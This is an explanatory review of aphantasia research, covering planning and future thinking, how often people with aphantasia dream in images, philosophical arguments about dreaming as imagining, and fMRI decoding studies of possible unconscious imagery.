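The two groups in Dawes's 2022 study differed most when they imagined the future. Dawes wrote that the aphantasia group's ability to simulate events was greatly diminished in "richness and specificity". People recalling a past event can draw on facts they stored at the time, such as who came and what went wrong, but for an invented event they have to make up every detail. A typical imager who pictures a beach may notice a sunshade and mention it, whereas a person with aphantasia has no image to inspect. Researchers have not yet shown that this explains the difference between the groups.

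Questionnaires can exaggerate the difference. Cavazos, Baskin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 450 American college students for *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* and found that those with extremely vivid imagery scored higher on future thinking. One statement used to measure future thinking was that imagining a future event "generates vivid mental images that are specific in time and place". A student with aphantasia would have to disagree, however carefully they had thought about the event. The low self-ratings in Dawes's 2020 survey could partly reflect similar wording.

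The interview avoids this problem, but people still score higher on it for describing more detail. Suppose two people are preparing for a trip. One can describe the station café, the noise and the smell of coffee, but hasn't noticed that the last train leaves before the concert ends. The other pictures nothing and has booked a room for the night. The first person would score higher despite having the worse plan.

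### Choosing a route, ordering steps and weighing options

The memory studies did not give participants planning problems, in which they would have to work out how to reach a goal. Monzel and colleagues suggest that complex decision-making could be impaired in aphantasia, along with imagining future events, but they did not test this possibility.

The coloured-ball puzzle in Pounder's study tests planning directly, because people must order steps and anticipate how each move will affect the next. People with aphantasia solved it as accurately as typical imagers, though perhaps more slowly on the longest problems, so they could evidently plan several moves ahead. But the puzzle is small and has fixed rules, so it doesn't show how people would plan a house move, where they have to decide for themselves what matters and what might go wrong.

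The evidence on how people with aphantasia choose a route is mostly indirect. A traveller needs to know how streets connect but not what they look like, and Jin and colleagues cite two studies in which people with aphantasia had no deficit in remembering where things were. The Bonn participants rated their sense of direction about as highly as typical imagers did. In Digard's study, however, one person found spatial awareness difficult. Another wondered whether they had images they could not access, and compared themselves to people who pick the right path but can explain it only by saying they felt like walking that way. Remembering locations is also a different ability from choosing a good route, which might have to avoid a steep hill or pass a pharmacy before it closes.

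Weighing options could be harder without images, but only for some decisions. Someone choosing between two flats can compare the rents and the journeys to work as facts, but may also want to know how it would feel to come home to each one on a winter evening. In some of the experiments described earlier, people with aphantasia had weaker bodily reactions to imagined scenes, so they might get less guidance from imagining this. They might also be less easily swayed by an attractive feature such as a balcony. One of Digard's participants said they rarely worried about the future, which could mean that they prepare less or that they prepare without distress.

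Many people with aphantasia plan by writing things down. Cavazos and colleagues interviewed 14 students with aphantasia and found that they relied heavily on lists and organising systems, talked material through, and linked new information to things they already knew. Some of the people who wrote to Digard and colleagues also used notes, including one who needed to write down the numbers in a calculation. Another had built a mental "filing system" that usually worked.

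The 450 students in Cavazos's survey also answered questions about how they studied. Some questions measured what education researchers call a strategic approach, which includes managing time and revising systematically. Scores for this approach did not differ significantly between students with different levels of imagery. This is some evidence that people with aphantasia plan normally in daily life, but the students were describing their own habits and may not have been as organised as they reported. People with serious trouble planning might also be less likely to reach college.

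A better test would give people a realistic problem, such as a list of errands with opening hours, travel times and a limited budget. Researchers could score each plan by how many errands it completed and how many constraints it broke, and ask separately how vividly the person had imagined the day. They could change one condition halfway through, for example by closing a road, to see how well people revised their plans. Half the participants should work without pen and paper. If people with aphantasia planned as well as typical imagers when both groups could take notes, but worse when neither could, that would suggest that they use written notes to keep track of steps that other people can picture.

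## Do people with aphantasia dream in images?

Most people with aphantasia say they see images in their dreams, although they cannot form them on purpose when awake. A sizeable minority say their dreams contain no images, and a few say they never dream.

Dreams can help show what is missing in aphantasia, because people rarely decide what to dream about. If someone who cannot picture a friend's face sees it clearly in a dream, their brain can evidently produce images, but they lack the ability to call one up at will. If their dreams are dim or imageless too, they may have difficulty producing images at all.

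### Three surveys

*Phantasia* (Zeman, Milton and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey, which asked about visual imagery in dreams, among many other things. Of the people who had contacted the researchers about unusually weak or vivid imagery, 2,000 scored between 16 and 23 on the VVIQ and 200 scored 75 or more. Another 200 people, whose scores were close to average, came from a local research register.

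| Group | Dream in images | Dream without images | Do not dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphantasia | 63.4% | 20.7% | 7.5% |
| Mid-range imagery | 89% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Very vivid imagery | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

These figures don't account for 8.4% of the aphantasia group. Even so, people with aphantasia were about three times as likely as the mid-range group to dream without images. Age probably doesn't explain this difference, because the mid-range group was older (57 on average, compared with 41) and people tend to remember fewer dreams as they age, which should have made the groups look more alike.

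The 63% figure could still be too high or too low for people with aphantasia in general, because these people had volunteered. Many of them mentioned their visual dreams without being asked. Someone puzzled by seeing pictures only when asleep may be especially likely to write to a researcher.

Zeman's team asked whether people dreamed in images, and someone who had one faint visual dream a year could truthfully say yes. Dawes and colleagues asked about degree and frequency in their 2020 survey, which also covered memory. They compared 267 people with aphantasia to 203 adults of similar average age and to 193 psychology students. Participants answered 39 questions about their dreams, such as how much colour they contained, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("a lot"). They reported how often they dreamed in a separate questionnaire.

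People with aphantasia reported fewer dreams than a comparison group of similar age (r = 0.37, a medium-to-large effect), and their dreams contained less of every kind of sensation (r = 0.38). They also reported less awareness that they were dreaming and less control over the dream (r = 0.25). But they described the spatial features of their dreams as about equally detailed, and the data were roughly three times as likely if the groups did not differ on this measure (a Bayes factor of about 3). This fits Phillips's proposal that spatial imagery survives in aphantasia.

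The spatial result is less secure because the students scored higher than the aphantasia group on every aspect of dreams, including the spatial one. The students were about 15 years younger on average, which could explain the difference, so the comparison with adults of similar age is better. However, a single questionnaire comparison is only modest evidence that people with aphantasia have intact spatial imagery in their dreams.

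The most recent survey began when two researchers, Arnold and Bouyer, compared their own dreams. Both say in *Do your dreams have smells?* (2026) that they have visual aphantasia. With Monzel, they surveyed 84 people with aphantasia and 121 others and published the results in *Scientific Reports*. Participants reported how often each sense featured in their dreams and how vividly they could imagine it when awake. They also thought about familiar situations, such as a dinner party or a day at home ill, and ranked the sensations that came to mind.

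ScienceAlert's *Some People Can't Picture Things While Awake, But See Them in Dreams* reports that 46% of the aphantasia group said they always had visual experiences in their dreams and about 8% said they never did. Most of the others presumably had visual dreams sometimes, although participants could also answer that they were unsure. ScienceAlert also reports that nobody in the comparison group had visual dreams, which is almost certainly a mistake, since 89% of Zeman's mid-range group had them. The intended claim may have been that nobody in the comparison group said they never had visual dreams.

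The 8% is hard to compare with Zeman's 20.7% because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who occasionally glimpses an image in a dream might choose "sometimes" on a frequency scale but answer "no" when asked whether they dream visually. The 2026 group also included some people with weak waking imagery, whereas Zeman's participants had to score 23 or below. Also, 8% of 84 is about seven people, so the true share could easily be half or nearly twice that.

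### What happens in a dream without pictures

People who dreamed without images told Zeman's team that their dreams consisted of stories, written text, ideas, sounds or emotions. Such a dream can have a plot and frighten the dreamer even though they see nothing. Most people have some experience of this, because even in visual dreams they often know things they don't see, such as that a stranger is really their brother.

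Bouyer's own dreams contain no sights or sounds. Infobae's *Qué descubrió la ciencia sobre los sueños de las personas sin imágenes* (2026) reports that she is continuously aware of a story, which she can control, and that she feels texture and movement. When awake, she can vividly imagine touch, taste and smell but cannot imagine herself speaking.

In Dawes's survey, people with aphantasia scored higher than the adults of similar age on only one question about dreams: how much time they spent thinking. Perhaps thought takes up more of a dream when there is less to look at. Thoughts may also be easier to remember than sights for someone who cannot picture the dream afterwards.

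Dreams that lack one of the senses are also common among typical imagers. In the 2026 comparison group, 37% said they had never smelled anything in a dream and 33% said they had never felt anything by touch, so a missing sense is not in itself a sign of an unusual imagination. Dreaming without images stands out because nearly everyone else sees things in their dreams.

### Do people lose control of images or the ability to make them?

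Zeman's team favour the explanation that deliberate imagery and dreaming activate the brain's visual areas differently. To picture something on purpose, a person relies on frontal and parietal networks to direct those areas, whereas dreaming starts with signals from the brainstem. If aphantasia affects only the frontal and parietal networks or their connections to the visual areas, a person's dreams can be as visual as anyone else's.

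Dawes and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their results. They think aphantasia reduces visual simulation in general, whether or not a person intends it. On this explanation, the brain has trouble generating images, and this difficulty at least partly remains during sleep and when images come to mind unexpectedly.

The two explanations make different predictions about other involuntary images, such as flashbacks, in which part of a past event suddenly returns, and the brief scenes that many people see as they fall asleep. They also make different predictions about lucid dreams, in which dreamers know that they are dreaming and can sometimes decide what happens.

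| Experience | If only voluntary control fails | If image generation is weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dreams | As visual as other people's | Fewer or fainter images |
| Flashbacks | Ordinary visual flashbacks | Rarer, fainter or without images |
| Falling asleep | Ordinary images | Few or faint images |
| Lucid dreams | Images appear, but the dreamer may be unable to summon or change them | Images are faint or absent, even if the dreamer controls the story |

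The evidence on ordinary dreams is mixed. Most people with aphantasia have visual dreams, which is hard to explain if they cannot generate images at all. But they are also three times as likely as others to dream without images, a difference that impaired voluntary control alone would not explain.

Dawes's lower averages could reflect two very different patterns. If 70% of people with aphantasia had dreams as rich in sensation as everyone else's and the other 30% had dreams with no sensation at all, the group's average would be 30% lower than normal, even though nobody had faint dreams. The average would be the same if every person with aphantasia had dreams that were 30% less rich in sensation.

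The 2026 survey gives some reason to think that people differ in this way. Vice's *People With Aphantasia Can't Visualize Anything. So How Do They Dream?* reports that some participants had almost no sensory imagination when awake and equally blank dreams, while others could imagine nothing on purpose but experienced all the senses in their dreams. Participants whose dreams closely matched their waking imagination in one sense also tended to show a close match in the others.

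Participants who had weaker imagery in a given sense when awake also tended to have weaker imagery in that sense when dreaming. The link was clearest for inner speech, hearing and taste, though generally only weak to moderate. Within the aphantasia group, the researchers found no such link for vision. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because nearly everyone in that group had very little waking visual imagery, leaving hardly any variation to compare with their dreams.

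*Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual*, a survey covering a wider range of imagery, did find that people who rated their waking imagery as more vivid also reported more vivid visual dreams and were more likely to report other internally generated images. This supports the idea that waking imagery and dreams share some mechanisms. However, part of the link could come from how people use rating scales, since someone who readily calls one experience vivid may do the same for another.

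Arnold's dreams show why a single explanation may not fit even one person. When awake, he can imagine fragments of music but not sights, touch, taste or smell. His dreams include sounds, a sense of movement and vivid sights, but still no touch, taste or smell. A failure of voluntary control would explain why he cannot picture things while awake, but not why the other three senses are also missing from his dreams, though many typical imagers also lack at least one of them.

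### Flashbacks and images at the edge of sleep

Of the 21 people in the 2015 letter, 17 had visual dreams and ten had some involuntary imagery while awake. *I Am Conscious, Therefore, I Am* notes that these flashes of imagery could come as people fell asleep.

These reports support the explanation based on control, but only for some people, because most of those with the lowest VVIQ score report no such flashes. Flashes are also less common than visual dreams, which might mean that sleep does more than remove the need for control. For example, it might make faint images easier to notice by shutting out the outside world, so a person whose brain generates weak images might see them only in dreams.

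Traumatic flashbacks should be a stronger test, because they can be intense and people usually try to stop them. Dawes and colleagues asked about reactions to stressful events, including "repeated, disturbing, and unwanted memories". The aphantasia group reported slightly fewer such intrusions than the adults of similar age (r = 0.14), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. They reported clearly fewer than the students (r = 0.35), but 73% of the students were women, compared with 48% of the aphantasia group, and young women have higher rates of post-traumatic stress.

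Even a clear reduction would be hard to interpret, because the question was about unwanted memories, not images. A person can be unable to stop thinking about a car crash without picturing it. The aphantasia group reported about as many stress symptoms overall as the adults of similar age, which suggests that lacking mental images does not generally protect people from the effects of trauma.

The case of MX, who suddenly lost his imagery, is better evidence that a person can have involuntary images without voluntary ones. He stopped dreaming in images at about the same time. His visual dreams later returned, and he began to have flashes of imagery, but he still could not picture things on purpose. This pattern suggests that visual dreaming and deliberate visualising share some brain systems but not all. But MX was one man with an acquired condition, and lifelong aphantasia may have a different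 cause.

This evidence makes it unlikely that aphantasia is purely a failure of control in everyone who has it. That could well be true of people who dream vividly with all their senses. For those with blank dreams, a weakened ability to generate images is the simpler explanation, and many people may have some of both problems. Arnold and Bouyer's team suggest that people may differ because brain regions involved in imagining fail to coordinate, and sleep may restore the coordination in only some of them. They did not measure brain activity, so this remains a guess.

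### Is dreaming a kind of imagining?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of experience a dream is. Some think it is a hallucination, so dreaming of a lighthouse is like seeing one that isn't there and believing it is there. Others think dreaming is a kind of imagining, and the dreamed lighthouse is the same kind of image that a person forms by closing their eyes and picturing one.

The philosopher Jonathan Ichikawa defends a version of the imagining view in which all mental images are subject to the will, meaning that it makes sense to try to control them, even if the attempt fails. A tune stuck in someone's head counts, because it makes sense to try to get rid of it.

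Cecily Whiteley, another philosopher, uses aphantasia to argue against this version:

1. If Ichikawa is right, the pictures in dreams are images of a kind that people actively produce.
2. People with aphantasia cannot actively produce visual images.
3. They should therefore have few or no visual dreams.
4. Most of them report rich visual dreams, so this version of the view is wrong.

Ichikawa could reply that dream images are subject to the will in a weaker sense, even for people with aphantasia. Whiteley answers that this weaker sense no longer distinguishes imagining from hallucinating, because a person can also try to get rid of a hallucination. She therefore proposes keeping the idea that dreaming is imagining but dropping the link to the will. On her account, dreamers imagine passively. They may feel as if they are making decisions, but they have temporarily lost the power to direct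 their own thoughts. If so, a person who cannot form an image on purpose could still dream in pictures.

Whiteley's argument works well against the claim that every mental image is something a person does. It is less useful for deciding whether dreams are passive imaginings or hallucinations, since both views allow people with aphantasia to have visual dreams. She points out that if dreams are hallucinations with no close tie to imagination, it is unclear why people who cannot visualise are more likely to dream without pictures. A defender of the hallucination view could answer that hallucinating and imagining are different experiences that use some of the same visual areas of the brain, so a weakness in those areas would affect both.

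Ichikawa also cited evidence from patients and children. The neurologist Mark Solms found that patients who lost the pictures from their dreams had lost their waking imagery too. Whiteley notes that only two of the 186 patients in Solms's effective sample had lost the pictures from their dreams, too few to show that the two losses always go together. The psychologist David Foulkes found that children with better visuospatial skills had more frequent and richer dreams. Those skills seem largely intact in aphantasia, so his finding gives little reason to expect people who lack object imagery not to dream.

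Whiteley suggests using lucid dreams to test her proposal. If people with aphantasia generally could not have them, that would support the idea that dreaming is passive. If they could have lucid dreams with pictures, that would count against it, at least if all dreams are of the same kind. Bouyer's dreams are always lucid but contain no pictures, so they meet neither condition. They show that aphantasia doesn't prevent lucid dreaming, and they include touch sensations, which she can also imagine at will.

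The lower ratings for awareness and control in Dawes's survey could mean that lucid dreams are rarer in aphantasia, but they don't show what happens when someone with aphantasia becomes lucid in a visual dream. A researcher could ask such a person to try to make a red door appear. If the dream stayed vivid but the door never appeared, that would be good evidence that voluntary control had failed while image generation was intact.

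### Remembering a dream and having one

All three surveys asked people to describe their dreams in general, often long after having them. Most dreams are soon forgotten, and the ones people remember may be unusually vivid or frightening. Someone who has ten imageless dreams and one visual nightmare may remember only the nightmare and report that they dream in pictures.

Aphantasia adds another difficulty because people who have it cannot check whether a dream was visual by picturing it again, as most people can. They may wake knowing that they were in a station and late for a train, with no image of either, and conclude that they saw nothing. Or they may reason that they must have seen the station because they knew it was there. If they are wrong, their reports will make visual dreams seem rarer or more common than they are. ScienceAlert reports that the aphantasia group in the 2026 survey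 was more likely to be unsure whether particular sensations had occurred.

In Dawes's survey, people with aphantasia reported fewer dreams than other people did. They may dream just as often but forget more of their dreams, since they also recall fewer details of their waking lives.

Waking people in a sleep laboratory would reduce these problems. Researchers can record a sleeper's brain waves and eye movements, wake them at chosen times and immediately ask what was in their mind. They could ask only about the last few seconds and let people answer either that they had no dream or that they had one but have already forgotten it. If people with aphantasia were more likely than typical imagers to report a forgotten dream, but no more likely to report having had none, their apparent shortage of dreams would come from forgetting.

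Such a study should also ask about sights, sounds, layout and knowledge separately, since people may answer a general question about "seeing" from what they know. It would need to wake each person many times to distinguish those who never have visual dreams from those who have them occasionally. It must also have a comparison group of the same age.

Even a report given immediately on waking depends on memory, so it could miss an image that faded within a second. It would also miss any perception-like activity that the sleeper never experienced. Recordings of brain activity just before each awakening could reveal such activity, if researchers can learn to recognise the pattern that an image produces in the brain's visual areas.

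## Does aphantasia leave images in the brain that are never experienced?

Researchers can already recognise some such patterns in people who are awake. In several recent studies, they used computer programs to work out from brain scans what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine, although those people reported no image. The patterns in their visual cortex therefore differed depending on what they were trying to imagine.

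People with aphantasia may form images without experiencing them. This would explain why they do so well at tasks that seem to need a mental picture, and it would make aphantasia a problem of awareness. But the activity seen in brain scans may instead reflect a shift of attention, a verbal label, or something else that isn't an image in any useful sense.

### Nanay's case for unconscious imagery

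The philosopher Bence Nanay argued for unconscious imagery before most of these scans existed. In *Unconscious mental imagery* (2020), he defines mental imagery as processing in the brain's early sensory areas that sensory input does not directly trigger. This definition doesn't require experience. People can perceive things unconsciously, as when a word flashes too briefly for them to notice but still affects what they do next. Nanay thinks it would be arbitrary to accept unconscious perception but rule out unconscious imagery, since he regards them as the same kind of processing with different triggers.

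He also points out that many famous imagery experiments don't measure experience. In mental rotation tasks, for example, researchers infer imagery from how response times rise with the angle of rotation, but the times could rise the same way even if no participant experienced a turning figure.

Nanay's first empirical argument comes from neglect, a condition in which people ignore one side of space after a stroke. They may eat from only the right half of a plate. Some also ignore one side of what they imagine, and French patients who pictured a map of France reported hardly anything on the neglected side. Nanay cites evidence that the visual cortex for that side is still active while such patients imagine a scene, and concludes that they have an image of it without being aware of it. This is suggestive, but activity alone doesn't show that their visual cortex represents the places they left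 out.

A rivalry experiment on people with ordinary imagery gives Nanay stronger evidence. Participants read a phrase such as "red apple" and then spent seven seconds either imagining the apple or trying not to. They pressed a button if an image came to mind anyway, and the researchers excluded those trials. Avoiding the image primed the colour red as much as forming it did. The effect disappeared when participants looked at a bright yellow screen while avoiding the image. Light should not interfere with a thought in words, so Nanay concludes that an unconscious image caused the priming. However, participants may have had brief images that they failed to notice or report.

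Nanay accepts that anyone who doubts unconscious perception will also doubt these two arguments. His argument from aphantasia avoids the problem because it starts from people who say they have no images. It relies on the woman whom Jacobs, Schwarzkopf and Silvanto tested, a 31-year-old PhD student who scored 16 on the VVIQ. She read the name of a shape, such as "triangle", and had a second and a half to imagine it inside a frame of four dots. Four seconds later another dot appeared, and she decided whether it lay inside or outside the imagined shape. The comparison group was right 89% of the time, and she did only about 3% worse.

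Nanay thinks the most straightforward explanation is that she used the same kind of image as everyone else, but unconsciously. Spared spatial imagery would explain her result equally well, since she only needed to know where the edges of the triangle were. A study of one participant could also have missed a moderate impairment.

The absence of priming in people with aphantasia seems to count against Nanay's view, because an unconscious image of red stripes should affect rivalry too. Nanay answers that those experiments tested only images that people try to form. People with aphantasia might still have unconscious images that arise involuntarily, like those of the participants who tried not to think of an apple. The Budapest rivalry study found slight priming after thought without a picture, but this is only weak support because the thought itself may have caused the priming.

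### Blindsight for the mind's eye

Nanay claims that some people with aphantasia have unconscious images. In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight*, Michel, Morales and colleagues go further. They think unconscious imagery is clearly the best account of most cases. They compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which patients say they cannot see certain things but can still identify features of them when forced to choose an answer.

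Michel's team use the comparison with blindsight to suggest why people with aphantasia describe thin personal memories in interviews. Someone with blindsight doesn't volunteer that a light has flashed because they aren't aware of seeing it. Similarly, people with aphantasia may have visual details in memory but leave them out of their accounts because they don't experience them. If so, tests that offer a choice of answers should reveal more of these details than interviews do. The drawing study is consistent with this prediction, but its recognition test was too easy to settle the question.

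Michel and his co-authors also need to explain why imagining has so little effect on binocular rivalry, pupil size and sweating in people with aphantasia. They suggest that participants may not have followed the instructions, because forming an image may seem impossible to them and the experiments neither rewarded trying nor penalised giving up.

This explanation would be hard to rule out for any single experiment, but it does not fit all of them. In the pupil study, people with aphantasia showed signs of mental effort, and the brain scans described below show that they do something specific when asked to imagine a particular pattern.

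Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026), in *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, object to the analogy with blindsight. People with blindsight usually do only a little better than chance and feel that they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia often do as well as typical imagers and say that they "just know" the answer. The woman in Nanay's example was about as confident in her answers as the comparison group, so she had conscious access to the answers even if she had no conscious image.

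Michel and colleagues could accept this, since they don't claim that aphantasia is ordinary imagery without awareness. They propose the term "blank access" for information that a person can use in reasoning without any accompanying experience. But a person who knows a fact can also use it without picturing anything. To show that people with aphantasia have blank access to an image, and don't simply know facts, researchers need evidence about the kind of representation those people use.

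### What would count as an unconscious image?

Most brain activity goes unnoticed, so an unconscious image must meet further conditions. It should correspond to what the person would perceive if the object were present. It should also help the person do the task, since unconscious images were proposed mainly to explain how people with aphantasia succeed at such tasks.

Blomkvist, in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, divides the first requirement into content and format. Content is what a representation is about, and format is how it represents that content. A photograph of a lighthouse and the sentence "there is a white lighthouse on the rocks" share some content but differ in format. Blomkvist argues that an unconscious image of a grating should share both content and format with the perception of that grating. If it had the format of a sentence, there would be little reason to call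 it an image.

Nanay's earlier work generally required imagery to correspond to perception. His 2024 book *Mental Imagery* drops that requirement, although he still expects the two to correspond in the vast majority of cases. The looser definition lets more brain activity count as imagery, but that activity may be less useful for explaining how someone performs a task. For example, a person can use an image to mentally rotate a figure only if the image preserves something of the figure's shape.

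### How researchers decode a brain scan

Functional MRI measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. A decoder is a program that learns which pattern across the voxels goes with which stimulus. Researchers train it on some trials and test it on others. If people are looking at one of two gratings, a decoder that learned nothing would be right 50% of the time.

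In cross-decoding, researchers train the decoder while people look at the gratings and test it while they imagine them. Dijkstra (2024) explains in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* that if the decoder succeeds, the patterns for seeing and imagining are similar in that part of the brain.

Suppose there are only two voxels, A and B, with these levels of activity:

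| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing red | 6 | 4 |
| Seeing green | 4 | 6 |
| First person imagines red | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| First person imagines green | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Second person imagines red | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second person imagines green | 5 | 5 |

A decoder trained on the trials with real gratings could learn to label a trial red whenever A is more active than B. This rule also works when the first person imagines the gratings, although the difference is smaller. It fails for the second person, whose two voxels are always equally active. A decoder trained on the second person's attempts to imagine could still tell red from green, because the voxels' total activity is 11 for red and 10 for green. The second person's brain activity carries information about the colour, but in a different form from the one it takes during seeing.

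Most of this research concerns the early visual cortex, at the back of the brain. It includes the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. V1 is laid out like a map of the visual field, so neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring cells. Each half of the brain represents the opposite side of the scene.

Dijkstra explains that this detailed map makes imagery hard to study. If someone imagines a tree slightly further to the left on each trial, the pattern in V1 will also change, and the average may show nothing. Researchers therefore prefer simple patterns that people can imagine in a fixed place.

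Imagery also need not raise overall activity. In *Spiking the Mind*, Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson (2026) argue that during imagery, signals from higher areas often adjust existing activity in the early visual cortex, and frequently reduce it. They question the common assumption that imagery is perception in reverse, with these signals making cells fire. An image might then change the pattern of activity in V1 without increasing the total.

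### Decodable gratings that do not resemble seen ones

In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran much the kind of test Nanay had asked for. They scanned 15 or 16 people with aphantasia (published accounts differ) and a similar number of typical imagers. Participants looked at coloured gratings in different parts of their visual field and, on other trials, tried to imagine them. The researchers had confirmed aphantasia with both the VVIQ and the rivalry task.

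A decoder could use activity in V1 to identify what people were trying to imagine, equally well in people with aphantasia and typical imagers. But a decoder trained on activity from seeing gratings could identify imagined ones only in typical imagers. In people with aphantasia, the activity was also on the wrong side of the brain for vision. When they tried to imagine a grating on the right, the signals appeared in the right half of V1, which normally represents the left side of a scene.

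Chang's team call this "imageless imagery" and suggest that V1 contains a representation with less sensory information or transformed information. The title of an earlier version, Meng, Chang and colleagues' *Imageless imagery in aphantasia*, also included the phrase "non-sensory imagery".

The result weakens the suggestion by Michel's team that people with aphantasia don't follow instructions to imagine. These participants had shown little priming, yet their V1 activity depended on which grating they were trying to imagine, so they must have been doing something different for each one.

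It is less clear what they were doing. A decoder uses any reliable difference between conditions, including differences unrelated to an image. Attending to the place where the grating should have been, or moving their eyes slightly towards it, could have changed the pattern in participants' V1. Silently naming the colour might have too. The wrong-sided activity makes an ordinary image less likely but doesn't show what produced the pattern instead.

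People with aphantasia also had a weaker response in V1 when they looked at real gratings, so their difference from typical imagers may not be limited to imagination. A weaker response could make cross-decoding harder, because the decoder has a less distinct pattern to learn from. But a decoder could still tell the seen gratings apart, so the weaker response probably isn't the whole explanation.

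### Sounds that leave a trace in visual cortex

Researchers can also look for involuntary images by playing sounds that suggest a scene. *Decoding Sound and Imagery Content in Early Visual Cortex* (2014) showed that this was possible in blindfolded volunteers, who heard birdsong, traffic and a talking crowd. A decoder identified the sound from early visual cortex about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The small margin is typical of how faint these signals can be. Because the volunteers saw nothing, the information had to come from hearing or imagining.

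Cabbai and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, similarly compared typical imagers and people with aphantasia. When people with aphantasia simply listened to evocative sounds, such as a cat meowing, a decoder could identify the sounds from activity in their primary visual cortex, although they reported no image. When they deliberately tried to imagine, decoding fell to chance, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*.

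This is roughly what we would expect from Nanay's distinction between voluntary and involuntary imagery. A meow might trigger an unconscious image of a cat, while trying to visualise the cat might fail to produce that image or even disrupt it. It also fits the fact that many people with aphantasia dream in pictures.

But a sound can change activity in V1 without producing an image. Sounds differ in rhythm, loudness and how much attention they attract, and any of these might affect visual areas. The finding would be better evidence for images if the pattern produced by a meow resembled the pattern produced by seeing a cat. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that both patterns reflected only the thought of a cat.

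Cabbai's result for deliberate imagery also seems to conflict with Chang's, since a decoder could identify the gratings that people tried to imagine in Chang's study but not the scenes in Cabbai's. The difference in material may explain this. Chang's participants all tried to imagine the same few gratings in set positions, whereas a person told to imagine a cat can choose its position, size and colour, which gives a decoder much less regular patterns to identify.

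### Does the activity help people remember?

Neither study shows that the activity in V1 helps people with a task. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (Weber et al., 2024) provides better evidence that it does. The researchers asked strong and weak imagers, some of them with aphantasia, to remember a picture for a short time. During the delay, they could reconstruct the picture from activity in early visual cortex equally accurately in both groups. The reconstructed information was also closely related to how precisely people remembered the picture.

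Michel's team treat this as strong support for unconscious images. It is the closest anyone has come to showing that a representation in the visual cortex helps people who experience no image perform a task. But participants had just seen the picture, so their visual cortex only had to preserve a pattern, not create one. A person might be able to hold a pattern for ten seconds but not produce one from long-term memory.

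The link with precision also does not show that the pattern in the visual cortex helps people remember. People who looked more attentively may have had both a clearer pattern and a more accurate memory, even if they relied on a representation elsewhere in the brain when they answered. To test whether the pattern contributes, researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether memory got worse. Bright background light might do this, but in Keogh and Pearson's experiment it impaired memory only in strong imagers, which counts against the view that both groups rely on the same signals.

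The conference abstract *Aphantasia: Not the problem of neural representation?* reports testing remembering and imagining in the same people. Participants either saw two gratings and kept one in mind for 11 seconds, or saw arrows and imagined a grating with the same tilt. In everyone, including those with aphantasia, decoders could distinguish the tilts of seen, remembered and imagined gratings. The abstract describes the imagined patterns as sensory-like, but distinguishing tilts within each condition doesn't establish that, as the second person in the two-voxel example illustrates.

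### Are they images if they do not match perception?

In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue that the activity Chang's team found is not unconscious imagery. In typical imagers, the brain reuses some of the patterns produced during seeing, and researchers took this overlap as evidence that mental images resemble perception. Scholz and colleagues see no good reason to call the activity an image without that overlap. They extend the argument to other studies of aphantasia, including some of Liu's own.

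Their argument is convincing as far as Chang's results go. Those results also fail the test that Nanay himself proposed in 2020. He said it would be hard to deny unconscious imagery if the woman in his example had a map-like pattern of a triangle in V1 or neighbouring V2. The pattern Chang found was on the wrong side of the brain, so it is not a map of that kind.

One explanation, which Blomkvist says Chang's team favour, is that the image is present but may be "warped" or "shifted", so that a decoder trained on brain activity during seeing cannot detect it. She replies that this keeps the word "imagery" but gives up what made unconscious images useful. They were supposed to explain success at memory and rotation tasks by preserving the layout of what people see. If they have another format, someone still has to explain how it helps with those tasks.

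Her objection is strong but perhaps not decisive. A map printed upside down still preserves the distances between towns, so a person could use it to plan a route. If the activity in aphantasia preserved similar relations, with similar gratings producing similar patterns, it might perform many of the functions of an image despite being on the wrong side of the brain. Researchers could check this by comparing how the patterns change across many gratings with slightly different tilts, since telling two or three gratings apart wouldn't show that these relations are preserved.

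There is also evidence that the patterns sometimes match. In the conference abstract *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa (2025) describes a more elaborate form of cross-decoding. He used an artificial neural network, a program that analyses pictures in stages, to describe objects by features ranging from simple to complex. He then trained decoders to predict these features from activity in several visual areas while people looked at pictures, and applied the decoders to activity in the same people while they imagined objects.

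The decoders identified the category of the imagined object more often than chance in people with aphantasia, though slightly less accurately than in typical imagers. If this holds up, the claim that seeing and imagining share no patterns of brain activity in people with aphantasia is too strong.

The two findings may both be right, because they concern different material and different parts of the brain. Chang's team looked for striped patches in V1, while Horikawa's decoders covered a range of visual areas and features. People with aphantasia may have perception-like patterns in higher visual areas for what an object is, but not in V1 for exactly where its edges are. Horikawa's result would then also fit fairly abstract knowledge of how cats look. A full paper would need to show which areas and features produced the effect.

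The evidence so far supports the conclusion that people with aphantasia have content-specific activity in visual cortex that they do not experience as an image. It does not yet show that any of them has an unconscious image in the stricter sense, because no study has found, in the same people, a pattern of activity that matches perception, arises without an object in view and demonstrably helps them with a task. Mckilliam and Kirberg (2025), in *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis*, add that a surprising number of people who report no images show significant priming. These people would be good candidates in a search for unconscious images, but group averages hide them.

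### A disconnected imagery network

Some researchers think V1 is the wrong place to look. *Aphantasia and the Mechanisms of Visual Mental Imagery* (Bartolomeo, 2026) reviews evidence from brain scans and neurological patients and rejects the classical view that imagery depends on reactivating the early visual cortex. Bartolomeo argues that imagery depends instead on interaction between high-level visual areas, frontal and parietal networks, and a small region in the left temporal lobe called the fusiform imagery node. This region probably links what things look like with what they mean.

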